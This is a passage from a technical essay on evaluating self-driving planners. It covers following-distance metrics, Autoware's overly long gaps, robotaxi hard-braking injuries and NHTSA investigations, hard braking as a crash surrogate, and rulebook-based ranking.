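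Planner B is more worrying. If the leader braked at 8 m/s² during those six seconds, and the follower responded after 0.9 seconds and braked at 5 m/s², they would collide at a closing speed of about 9 m/s (32 km/h). Planner A would stop just in time under the same conditions.

The worst shortfall, as a percentage of the minimum, ranks A and B correctly, at 4% for A and 70% for B. But it depends on a single moment, so one bad measurement can give a good drive a poor score, and a planner that tailgates once can score the same as one that does it every minute. Adding up the shortfall over time again ranks A worse, with a total of 22.5 seconds against 4.2 for B. (The total is in seconds because the shortfall is a fraction.) Squaring the shortfall before adding it up ranks A better, at 0.8 against 2.9 for B.

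The collision speed under a stated braking scenario is probably the best single measure of a violation's severity. It gives heavy weight to large shortfalls in distance because they would lead to faster collisions, and people outside the field can understand its unit. An evaluator can report the worst value alongside the share of time in violation to capture both brief lapses and habitual violations.

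The result depends on the minimum following distance, whichever summary an evaluator uses. A planner that always keeps 30 m at 20 m/s never violates the minimum under the brisk RSS settings but always violates it under the cautious ones. If evaluators also published the distribution of time gaps, others could apply their own minimum.

When another driver cuts in and shortens the gap, the evaluator should treat that gap separately. The evaluator can measure how long the planner takes to restore the minimum after the other vehicle has entered the lane. Until then, the shortfall should count against the planner only if it fails to widen the gap, or if it could have predicted the cut-in and slowed down earlier. When the automated vehicle changes lanes, the evaluator should measure the gap it leaves to the car behind. Regulation 157 requires that gap to be at least 1 second if the car behind is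 no faster than the automated vehicle.

Scoring recovery time alone can reward needlessly hard braking. In the earlier example, with 15 m left after a cut-in at 60 km/h, gentle braking restores the UN minimum distance in 4.7 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² restores it in about 1.1 seconds, but slows the car by 16 km/h and may force the driver behind to brake hard too. Gentle braking is better if TTC is long and the leader is not slowing down, so an evaluator should set a generous time limit for recovery and score the braking and jerk within it.

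## Autoware's following test and the cost of a long headway

RSS and Regulation 157 set a minimum following distance but no maximum, so a car that stays far behind the one ahead satisfies both. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues reported a test that also detects gaps that are too long. They tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source Autoware software, in 120 runs behind another car. It never hit the car ahead, but the median of its shortest time gaps while cruising was 8.51 seconds, almost four times the 2.2 seconds they treat as the upper end of normal.

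The researchers did all 120 runs in a simulator and gave the software the exact positions of other vehicles instead of testing its perception. They use "time headway" to mean the time gap.

### Starting, cruising and stopping

Each run began with Autoware stopped behind a stationary car. The lead car pulled away, held a steady speed until the distance between the cars settled, and then braked to a stop. The researchers varied the lead car's acceleration, speed and braking to make 40 cases, and ran each case three times. They sorted the results into five zones: aggressive, assertive, normal, conservative and ultra-conservative.

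| Stage | Measure | Normal | Ultra-conservative | Autoware's range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Delay after the lead car moves | 0.8–2.0 s | Above 3.5 s | 1.9–2.9 s | 2.0 s |
| Cruising | Shortest time gap | 0.9–2.2 s | Above 3.0 s | 5.54–9.40 s | 8.51 s |
| Emergency stop | Distance when Autoware starts to brake | 5–10 m | Above 15 m | 17.3–59.6 m | 41.1 m |
| Emergency stop | Distance after both cars stop | 1–3 m | Above 5 m | 7.42–7.75 m | 7.52 m |

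The cruising zones come mostly from outside sources. A gap below 0.9 seconds, the German threshold for a fine, is assertive, and one below 0.5 seconds, near the bottom of the human range, is aggressive. The normal zone covers the settings in the adaptive cruise control standard. Anything above the 3 seconds that driving manuals recommend is ultra-conservative. This limit is strict, since it would class a driver as ultra-conservative for following the US National Safety Council's advice and adding a second for rain.

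The researchers set the zones for the start of braking by their own judgement, without accounting for speed. Autoware's free-flow speed in this test was 8.3 m/s, and at that speed a normal time gap of 2.2 seconds is 18 m. Under these zones, a car that kept that gap and reacted at once when the leader braked would count as ultra-conservative.

The cruising result is extreme, though. A median distance of 41 m at the start of braking suggests that the lead cars were typically doing about 5 m/s (18 km/h). At that speed, a headway of 8.51 seconds is a gap of 43 m. The cautious RSS settings require 10.6 m, and would require only 12 m even if the car ahead could stop instantly.

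Gentle braking may explain much of the distance. Within the normal braking and jerk limits of Autoware's obstacle-stop module, a stop from 5 m/s takes about 27.5 m. Autoware also leaves a 7.5 m gap after stopping, so it would need about 35 m if it treated the car ahead as a fixed obstacle. But Liu and colleagues tested the software as a black box, so the match could be a coincidence.

### Why competence and caution get separate marks

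Liu and colleagues say a system has a "competency", such as following a car, if it avoids a collision in every sampled case. They assess its caution separately, from the margins it leaves. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why margins can be too small or too large. Late braking and near misses make other road users hesitate and lose confidence, even without a crash. Very wide margins slow traffic, and a car that brakes harder or earlier than other drivers expect may be struck from behind.

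Autoware's result shows why the two marks should stay separate, because its long gap made the competency test easy. If a car 41 m ahead stopped dead, Autoware could stop from 5 m/s by braking at 0.3 m/s². The lead cars braked at up to 7 m/s², but Autoware never had to brake nearly that hard. Its pass is therefore weak evidence that it could handle an emergency stop from a normal following distance.

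The cut-in test is more revealing because the other car sets the distance. Liu and colleagues ran it 108 times, again without a collision. In every run, Autoware started braking within 0.1 seconds and its deceleration averaged between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s², although the deceleration required to avoid a collision ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s².

Autoware's caution behind other cars did not extend to the rest of its driving, which shows that a long following distance does not guarantee a safe planner. Autoware failed eight of the 14 competencies and hit a pedestrian who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs. In simulated city traffic, it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver.

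### Lost capacity and cut-ins

The most certain drawback of a long gap is that it reduces road capacity. The number of vehicles a lane can carry per hour is 3,600 divided by the average time headway in seconds. At 5 m/s, a 5 m car takes one second to pass, so a time gap of 1.5 seconds means a headway of 2.5 seconds and 1,440 vehicles an hour. With a time gap of 8.5 seconds, the lane carries about 380. If only one car in ten kept the longer gap, the lane would still lose 22% of its capacity. On a quiet road the loss affects nobody, and on a busy one other drivers recover some of it by moving into the gap.

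A car that keeps a long gap loses time whenever another driver cuts in. If the other car cuts in 8 m ahead while both are moving at 5 m/s, a planner that keeps a gap of 8.5 seconds has to fall back by about 35 m, which delays the car by 7 seconds. A planner that keeps a gap of 2.2 seconds falls back by 3 m, which delays the car by 0.6 seconds.

The best road data on cut-ins come from Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. In 25,906 short recordings made by Waymo's cars, they found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human drivers nearby. The median distance between the cutting-in car and the car behind it was 7.58 m for Waymo and 9.57 m for human drivers. The Waymo cars were also travelling faster, and at the median speeds these distances are time gaps of roughly 0.6 and 1.0 seconds.

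This is less serious than it sounds, because the cutting-in car was typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, so the gap was already growing. The tightest cut-ins, below 5 m, were also less common ahead of Waymo (9.1%) than ahead of human drivers (14.4%).

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers either exploit an automated car's caution or trust it to slow down smoothly. The difference persisted when they compared cars at similar speeds (7.51 m against 9.25 m), but they acknowledge that traffic density and Waymo's own longer following distance could also explain it.

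The data also cannot show whether a longer gap attracts more cut-ins. There were more cut-ins ahead of human drivers, but each recording contains one Waymo car and often many human drivers, so the raw counts can't be compared directly. The paper's main recommendation is that automated cars should leave at least 2 m more room when there is traffic in the next lane. If longer gaps attract more cut-ins, some of that extra room will be lost.

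Irritation among the drivers behind is plausible but harder to document. Alhuraish and colleagues cite studies by Wen and colleagues and by Rahmati and colleagues in which people followed automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. They might have been impatient or trusted the automated car because it drove predictably, and following distance alone doesn't show which. Either way, they had less room to stop if the automated car braked suddenly.

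### Do long gaps calm traffic waves?

When one car slows briefly, the driver behind may slow a little more, and so on until cars far back stop. If each car's drop in speed is 10% larger than that of the car ahead, a dip of 0.5 m/s grows to about 5 m/s over 24 followers, whereas if each drop is 10% smaller, the dip shrinks to 0.04 m/s.

*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines an experiment in which 25 people drove in single file on a straight road in Hefei, China. Their small changes in speed died out instead of growing into a wave. The researchers had no comparable line of real cars on adaptive cruise control, so they simulated one with a model fitted to a commercial system. The simulated line developed six bands of slow traffic that travelled backwards and grew.

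The measured results in this comparison are much more convincing than the simulated ones. In the calmest scenario, the simulated cars had a root-mean-square acceleration of 6.2 m/s², close to the 7.06 m/s² that Liu and colleagues use as the limit for braking on a dry road. No commercial cruise control drives like that for minutes at a time, so the 370% increase in fuel use that Zhou and colleagues calculate for this scenario is not credible. Human drivers do not always damp waves either. On circular tracks, they have produced stop-and-go waves without a bottleneck, and one automated car with a suitable controller was enough to calm the traffic.

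Zhou and colleagues attribute the human result to how people vary their following distance. In a second experiment with 11 drivers, the longest gaps began to grow more steeply with speed somewhere between 14 and 34 km/h, which left extra room to absorb a leader's braking. In recordings, 22 production cruise-control systems kept a nearly constant time gap instead. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it by changing how people followed.

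A long gap could smooth traffic if the planner uses it. Suppose the car ahead slows from 5 to 3 m/s for five seconds. If the follower holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 10 m, which would leave 33 m of a 43 m gap but only 1 m of an 11 m gap. A planner that brakes at 2 m/s² whether it needs to or not would still pass the slowdown on to the cars behind. Autoware's following test had no cars behind the Autoware vehicle, so the planner's effect on a line of traffic is unknown.

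### How closely people follow

Human drivers leave far less room than Autoware did. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (2019) fitted a curve to headways in 1,341 stretches of car-following from the NGSIM recordings of US freeways. The most common headway was about 1.3 seconds. The curve implies a median of 1.5 seconds, with about 20% of headways above 2.2 seconds and 11% below the German threshold for a fine. About one in 600 would exceed 5.54 seconds, Autoware's shortest cruising gap.

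Freeway driving is an imperfect comparison for a car travelling at 18 km/h. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018), one of the sources for Liu and colleagues' normal zone, gives a mean headway of 1.42 seconds on highways. Its example driver kept longer and more variable headways on local roads. A normal zone based on local driving would probably extend above 2.2 seconds, but not as far as 8 seconds.

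The gap people keep also depends on what they are following. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 63 people drove on a simulated motorway where between 20% and 80% of the other vehicles were automated trucks. As the proportion of trucks rose, the share of following time people spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%.

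The drivers spent more of their time behind trucks, where they kept longer gaps, but they had not become more cautious in general. Among drivers who followed both cars and trucks, gaps were below 1.5 seconds for 28.3% of the time behind cars but only 13.2% of the time behind trucks, and neither figure changed reliably as trucks became more common. The main difference was that drivers closed up behind trucks less often. Once they were following closely, their median gap was about 1.6 seconds behind either type of vehicle.

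The trucks were also 15 m long and blocked the view, so these results don't show that automation itself makes people keep back. Chen and colleagues note that drivers in road studies have instead followed trucks and vans more closely than cars. People also tend to underestimate distances in virtual-reality headsets like the one in this experiment, so the absolute gaps it measured may be too long.

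The variation between drivers is the more useful finding for planners. In Chen and colleagues' fitted model, the steady gap in close following is 1.0 seconds for drivers near the bottom of the range and 2.4 seconds for those near the top. A single "human-like" setting would therefore feel too close to some passengers and too slow to others.

### What passengers want

Passengers may not want the gap they would keep as drivers. In simulator studies, people who drove themselves rated risk and comfort about the same at all time gaps above a threshold, and worse at gaps below it. The threshold varied between people but not with speed. If passengers respond similarly, lengthening an already comfortable gap to 8 seconds would improve their ratings little.

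Speed seems to matter more when the car drives itself. In *How speed and visibility influence preferred headway distances in highly automated driving*, Siebert and Wallis (2019) had people rate their comfort while an automated car followed another vehicle. The comfortable time gap became shorter as speed increased. It generally also changed in fog or when a truck hid the lane ahead, so a planner with one fixed time gap is unlikely to suit passengers in all conditions.

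These passengers were content with a shorter time gap at higher speed, whereas a follower that brakes less hard than its leader needs a longer one to stay safe. Passenger comfort is therefore a good reason to avoid gaps that feel too close, but a poor basis for choosing the minimum gap.

### Gaps measured behind real robotaxis' leaders

Robotaxis on public roads appear to follow much more like people than Autoware did, though there are few measurements. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, filmed driverless taxis in the Phoenix area from a helicopter in January 2023. When a queue set off at a green light, the robotaxis crossed a reference line about 2 seconds after the human-driven car ahead. An earlier study of three US intersections found average headways of 2.31 seconds for the second car in a queue and 1.86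 seconds for the sixth.

That is encouraging, but it is based on seven cases, and pulling away from a light is different from cruising. These times are headways, so the time gaps were even shorter.

Waymo's public recordings offer far more cases, but in them every robotaxi that followed a human driver away from a light left a longer headway than the ones filmed in Phoenix. Zhang and colleagues point out that the recordings reflect software from before 2021 and that Waymo smoothed them, which can hide sudden starts and stops. The recordings may also overstate human caution, since the second car in a queue has an average headway of 2.89 seconds. The cut-in data come from the same collection, so they may not describe how people treat Waymo's cars today.

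*Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) compares five sets of recordings and finds more varied headways in the Waymo and Lyft sets, the two that include automated cars. It suggests that automation makes following behaviour less uniform. But those two sets come from roads with interrupted traffic, where headways vary anyway, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of automation.

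### Choosing between a long gap and a human one

The best argument for a longer gap is that it lets the car brake gently. At 20 m/s, a car that takes one second to respond needs a gap of 62 m, or 3.1 seconds, to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² if its leader brakes at 8 m/s². That is about twice the typical human gap. A slower sensor adds its full delay to the headway, and a wet road adds more if the follower's tyres grip less well than the leader's. Human drivers are a doubtful model, since about a tenth of the freeway headways were short enough for a fine in Germany.

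At city speeds the same reasoning supports a much shorter gap. With the same response time and braking, a car at 5 m/s needs 7.6 m, or 1.5 seconds. Adding a few metres for comfort and uncertainty would still keep the gap within the normal zone, where other drivers can predict what the car will do and the lane keeps most of its capacity. Autoware's 8.5 seconds therefore seems too long, and a sensible gap seems to be around 2 seconds in town and 3 or more at higher speeds or in rain.

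The main uncertainty is how other drivers respond. An operator could resolve much of it by randomly assigning gaps of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds to the same cars on the same roads. It would then count cut-ins per kilometre, along with hard braking by its own cars and the cars behind them. Passengers could rate each trip without knowing the setting.

The most informative result would be how long the car spends too close to the vehicle ahead, including after cut-ins. If the 3.5-second setting reduced that time without more hard braking by the vehicles behind, the longer gap would be worth some lost road capacity. If other drivers kept filling the gap and the car spent just as long too close, the longer setting would slow the trip without making it safer.

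## Hard braking by robotaxis

Robotaxi companies test new software on public roads with an employee in the driver's seat, ready to take over. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries in 2024 and 2025 among test drivers for Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Zoox, owned by Amazon. TechCrunch, a technology news site, found the cases in US workplace-injury records and published its investigation on 27 August 2026. Other outlets covered it in September.

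### Injuries without a collision

*Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, recorded 11 injuries in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. They included whiplash, sprains and back pain. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. The braking in at least two other cases also had no clear cause, so the software may have perceived an obstacle that was not there. Richman describes a Waymo test driver who took 175 days off after the car braked hard for children in its path. This may or may not be the Phoenix driver. If it is, the two reports differ on whether the braking had a known cause.

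Zoox's test drivers told TechCrunch that the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. They described repeated abrupt stops, some for road debris that did not exist. Some stops were "nogo" events, in which an internal fault shuts down the whole automated system and the car brakes abruptly, even at high speed.

The figure of 24 is only a rough guide to how many people hard braking has hurt. It appears to include injuries from other sudden movements, such as when a Waymo car unexpectedly reversed and its spinning steering wheel bent the test driver's hand until he heard a crack. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* adds that some of Waymo's cases happened in its depots. The records also have gaps. According to the *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Case Detail Data Dictionary* (2024) from OSHA, the US workplace-safety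 regulator, employers have had to submit details of each injury only since 2024, and only for sites with at least 100 employees in designated high-hazard industries.

Waymo called safety its main priority and cited the tens of millions of miles its cars had driven with human operators. Zoox said that it takes injuries to workers seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven.

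These cases show that harsh motion can hurt people in a car that hits nothing, even if such injuries are rare. When a car brakes, the seat belt slows the torso, but the neck has to slow the head. An emergency stop on a dry road can reach 8 m/s², four times the strongest pulse in the Delft simulator. The reported cases don't include deceleration figures, so they can't be used to set a safe limit. Test drivers spend whole shifts in cars with unfinished software, so a passenger's risk on a single trip is probably much lower than theirs.

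### Needed, late and false braking

Hard braking can be a necessary response to a real hazard, a late response to a foreseeable one, or a response to no hazard at all. Zoox (2025) gives an example of necessary braking in a crash report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. By the company's account, a cyclist on an electric bike crossed in front of the car against a red signal, and the car braked hard but could not avoid contact.

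Late braking is harder to recognise. *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* (Knutsson, 2026) reports that a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off on 23 January 2026. Even if a car brakes the moment a child appears, an evaluator should ask how fast it was going beforehand, because a child running into the road is foreseeable outside a school during drop-off.

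A single deceleration or jerk figure cannot distinguish necessary hard braking from late or mistaken braking. Suppose three cars each travel at 10 m/s (36 km/h), brake at 6 m/s² and stop in 8.3 m. The first brakes for a child who steps out from behind a van 11 m ahead. The second has a clear view of a parked lorry from 60 m away but starts braking only 9 m from it. The third brakes for a shadow. Peak deceleration is the same in all three cases, and so is peak jerk if the braking force builds up at the same rate.

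The difference is how hard each car needed to brake. For a stationary obstacle, the required deceleration is v²/(2d), where v is the car's speed and d is the distance left when braking starts. An evaluator can calculate this for when the hazard came into view, allowing 0.2 seconds for the car to respond, and again for when the car started to brake.

| Deceleration (m/s²) | Child | Lorry | Shadow |
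|---|---|---|---|
| Required when the hazard came into view | 5.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Required when braking began | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Actual | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Delay raised the braking required for the lorry from 0.9 to 5.6 m/s². The car that detected a shadow braked at 6 m/s², although it did not need to brake. This comparison extends the test suggested for Bench2Drive, which would measure a car's braking against the gentlest braking that would have worked.

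The evaluator still has to use judgement. It is foreseeable that a child might be hidden behind a van outside a school, so the calculation should start before the child becomes visible. Reasonable braking can also look unnecessary in hindsight, such as when a pedestrian strides towards the road but stops at the kerb. To judge such a case, the evaluator needs to know what the software predicted at the time and how confident it was.

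Braking for real hazards requires some false braking. If an object has a 2% chance of being a child, stopping for it will be unnecessary 49 times out of 50 and may still be right. But the car doesn't always have to brake at full force immediately. At 10 m/s, it could brake at 2 m/s² for half a second while its sensors collect more data, then brake at 8 m/s² if necessary. It would need 9.8 m to stop instead of 6.3 m, so this works only if the object is at least 9.8 m away.

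### The context regulators asked for

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated hard braking by Zoox and by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. NHTSA's closing summary of the Cruise case, *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), covers 7,632 hard-braking events. Events were counted based on thresholds such as rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". NHTSA concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist, and caused an injury. That is about one crash for every 760 hard-braking events, so the total alone is a poor measure of how often the braking was dangerous.

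NHTSA asked Zoox for much more detail. Its *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) required the company to count every time its software braked harder than 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), close to nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.05 m/s². Zoox also had to report its monthly mileage, from which a braking rate can be calculated, and to separate trips with and without passengers.

The request went further for incidents in which the car braked for a road user who was not ahead of it and contact followed. For each one, NHTSA wanted:

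- the car's speed when braking began and its peak deceleration
- video and the measured paths of the road users who influenced the decision, starting 30 seconds before the incident
- the paths the software had predicted for them, with its confidence in each prediction
- any fault in the automated system, and any action by a human operator.

This is most of what an evaluator needs to tell necessary, late and false braking apart. The 30 seconds of history can show whether the car could have slowed down earlier, and the predictions can show whether it braked for something that was never going to happen. The fault record would also identify "nogo" stops, which are caused by a problem in the car rather than on the road. A car has to stop when its software can't be relied on, but that alone doesn't justify braking as hard as possible.

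### When a robotaxi is struck from behind

Needless braking can endanger people outside the car as well. On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a Zoox test car braked unnecessarily hard for a bicyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who had accelerated, apparently to overtake the car, hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car. According to Zoox, its software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcyclist hit the car.

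NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to Zoox's cars. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Cruise's cars had a similar weakness. The company's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) says they could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind, because the software might mispredict that road user's path or the sensors might lose precision at close range.

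A following driver who leaves too little room is often liable for the crash, but the robotaxi's planner may still have driven badly. Suppose a robotaxi and the car behind it are both travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a time gap of 1.2 seconds, which is above the German threshold for a fine. The driver behind takes 1.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², the car behind hits it at about 5 m/s (19 km/h). If the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s², the driver behind can stop in time by braking only slightly harder than that. The follower should have left more room, but if the robotaxi braked for a shadow, its planner could have prevented the crash by braking more gently, without any loss of safety.

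nuPlan's collision score does not count such strikes against the planner. A fairer score would do so when they follow needless hard braking, whoever is legally at fault.

Both companies recalled their software but disputed that recalls were necessary. Cruise told the regulator that unexpected braking was much rarer in its cars than among human drivers, and that it filed the recall to resolve the investigation. Zoox argued that the two issues it had identified were too unlikely and too mild in their effects to count as defects, and reported no repeat of either after 28 April 2024. These replies address the size of the risk but do not rebut the finding that unnecessary braking contributed to crashes. Both companies reduced the problem with software updates, which suggests that it was avoidable.

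Some rear-end crashes have nothing to do with how the robotaxi brakes. In June 2026, an SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo car stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, according to the company's report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In May 2024, a car hit a Waymo vehicle from behind on a Los Angeles freeway and injured its test driver. The Machine Record's *A speeding car struck a Waymo vehicle in autonomous mode from behind* reports Waymo's estimate that the other car was going about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone, though the police could not say which vehicle was at fault.

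Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious errors by other drivers. The Cruise and Zoox cases show that hard braking sometimes contributes to a robotaxi being hit from behind, but not how often. To estimate that, an evaluator would need to know what share of these collisions came within a few seconds of the robotaxi braking hard, and what share of that braking was unnecessary.

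### Does hard braking predict crashes?

If hard braking predicted crashes reliably, evaluators could compare planners without waiting for enough crashes to happen. Cruise's totals were 7,632 hard-braking events and 10 crashes. If an update cut both by 30%, the drop to about 5,300 hard-braking events would be unmistakable, but the drop to 7 crashes could easily be chance.

Most of the evidence concerns human drivers. In *Can vehicle longitudinal jerk be used to identify aggressive drivers?*, Feng, Bao and colleagues (2017) used recordings of everyday driving to measure how often each driver produced large positive jerk with the accelerator and how often they produced large negative jerk with the brake. The study defined aggressive drivers in three ways, by speeding, by tailgating, and by involvement in crashes or near-crashes. The jerk measures could identify the aggressive drivers under each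 definition.

*Jerky driving—An indicator of accident proneness?* found that drivers who produced more "critical" jerks in normal driving were more likely to be involved in accidents. *Is there a way to tell who is prone to car accidents?* reports the findings.

*A method for identifying aggressive driving by using naturalistic driving data* (2018) applied the same two jerk measures to tailgating, using data from 93 drivers and about 73,000 km of following other cars. Tailgaters used large negative jerk significantly more often. This suggests that jerk can indicate risk partly because drivers who follow closely have less time to respond and so have to brake more abruptly. Limiting a planner's jerk without lengthening its following distance would remove this sign of risk but increase the danger, because the car would need more room to stop.

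The largest recent study, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), compares roads rather than drivers. It combined hard-braking data from cars using Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes. It covered about 100,000 road segments in California, with roughly 1.3 million crashes, and 66,000 in Virginia, with roughly 430,000. Hard braking was far more common than crashes, with average rates on California's local roads of 0.03 hard-braking events per mile and 7.5 crashes per million miles, a ratio of about 4,000 to one.

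After adjustment for road type, ramps and number of lanes, segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the link was much stronger in Virginia. The coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the hard-braking rate is associated with 17% more crashes per mile in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but with so many segments even a tiny effect can be statistically significant.

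One of the paper's examples shows how little the California coefficient explains. Where two busy freeways meet in the San Francisco Bay Area, the hard-braking rate is more than 70 times the state's freeway average, and the site had over 80 crashes in ten years. In the model, a 70-fold increase in hard braking alone would raise the predicted crash rate by about 9%, while a ramp would raise it about 3.5-fold.

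Li and colleagues also compared recent hard braking with crashes from earlier years, so the link mainly reflects lasting features of a place, such as an awkward junction. Hard braking can help a road authority choose which junction to examine. But when two planners drive on the same roads, the one that brakes hard more often isn't necessarily more dangerous.

Li and colleagues cite two conditions for a surrogate: it should have a similar cause to the crashes it stands for, and it should often occur together with them. Hard braking by a planner only partly meets the first. Braking for a hazard that isn't there can directly cause a rear-end collision, and late braking can be a sign that the planner detects hazards too slowly. But a planner that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit them without braking, so a count of hard braking can leave out some of the most severe crashes.

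Developers can also lower a planner's hard-braking count by making it slower to brake when a hazard is uncertain, and the count would fall even if the planner hit more people. A human driver who brakes hard less often has probably started to look further ahead or leave more room, but a planner's count could fall because developers changed one number in its software. Evaluators should therefore report late and false braking separately, per mile on comparable roads, and check both against missed hazards.

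### Ride complaints and Waymo's crash record

Passengers have complained about robotaxis' braking too. Hively (2026), in *Robotaxis Aren't Always A Smooth Ride*, reports that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. But Waymo calculates that over about 171 million driverless miles through December 2025, its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% (544) fewer causing any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

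The comparison includes crashes that were other drivers' fault, so it already counts any rear-end crashes that Waymo's braking helped cause. Even if unnecessary braking adds some crashes, the cars still have far fewer than human drivers. Caution may contribute to both the complaints and the low crash rate, because software that brakes for objects it is unsure about will stop unnecessarily more often but miss fewer real hazards.

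The crash record cannot show whether braking injures people inside the car when there is no collision. It covers only driverless trips, so it leaves out test drivers, and it would also leave out a passenger who hurt their neck in a sudden stop without a collision.

Such injuries could be common enough to matter. The published reductions imply about 120 injury crashes in 171 million driverless miles, or 0.7 per million. If Waymo's test drivers covered 20 million miles in 2025, a purely illustrative figure, Transdev's 11 injuries would come to 0.55 per million miles. The two rates are not equivalent, because a workplace sprain may be milder than a crash injury and the crashes also hurt people outside the car. But if passengers were injured at anywhere near this rate, their injuries would add substantially to those in the crash record. Robotaxi companies could settle the question by publishing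 passenger injuries from braking and swerving, with or without a collision, alongside their crash figures.

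## Ranking planners by priority rules or human ratings

After measuring jerk, following distance and progress, an evaluator still has to decide which of two planners is better. nuPlan and NAVSIM use some measures as multipliers and combine the rest in a weighted sum. *Driving on Registers* (2026) points out that a weighted sum lets a planner offset a worse score on one measure, such as comfort, with a better score on another, such as progress.

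Suppose two planners complete a route without a collision. An evaluator scores each from 0 to 1 on headway (weight 5), comfort (weight 2) and progress (weight 5).

| | Headway | Comfort | Progress | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | (5 + 1 + 4) / 12 ≈ 0.83 |
| Planner B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | (4.5 + 2 + 4.5) / 12 ≈ 0.92 |

B ranks above A, although it followed more closely. A would rank higher only if headway had a weight above 15, three times its current weight. Even then, extra comfort could make up for a smaller loss of headway.

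### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method without such trade-offs, which the self-driving company nuTonomy used to specify how its cars should behave. A rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules, some of which have priority over others. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less.

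When the rules are in a single order from most to least important, the evaluator compares two planners on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. If headway is the top rule and planner A does better on it than planner B, A ranks higher regardless of comfort or progress.

Rules can also have equal priority. One outcome then ranks above another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Developers may merge equal rules into one, for example with a weighted sum. An evaluator could therefore rank headway first, then weigh comfort against progress.

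Developers can also leave two rules unranked. In one of the paper's examples, a car encounters an obstacle in its lane. It can stop, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane line and leave more room. Getting past has the highest priority, but the rulebook does not rank staying in the lane against keeping clear of the obstacle. Both ways of passing therefore rank above stopping, but neither ranks above the other. Developers can add the missing priority later without reversing any earlier ranking. A benchmark built this way might have no single winner, which is reasonable if people disagree about the priorities.

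The best argument for rulebooks is that people can debate priorities more easily than weights. A passenger or a regulator can judge whether avoiding injury matters more than a smooth ride, but few could say whether comfort deserves a weight of 2 or 3. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations to set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. They put human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom, but consider every priority below human safety open to discussion. nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

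The main weakness of priority rules is that a tiny gain on a high-priority rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. In one planning experiment, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detects two oncoming vehicles about 12 m away, one of them in its own lane. The car can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs about 13 m to stop and cannot avoid a crash. When all collisions count equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that are its own fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Some people would defend this choice to put avoiding blame above reducing the force of the crash.

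### When the shortfall is tiny

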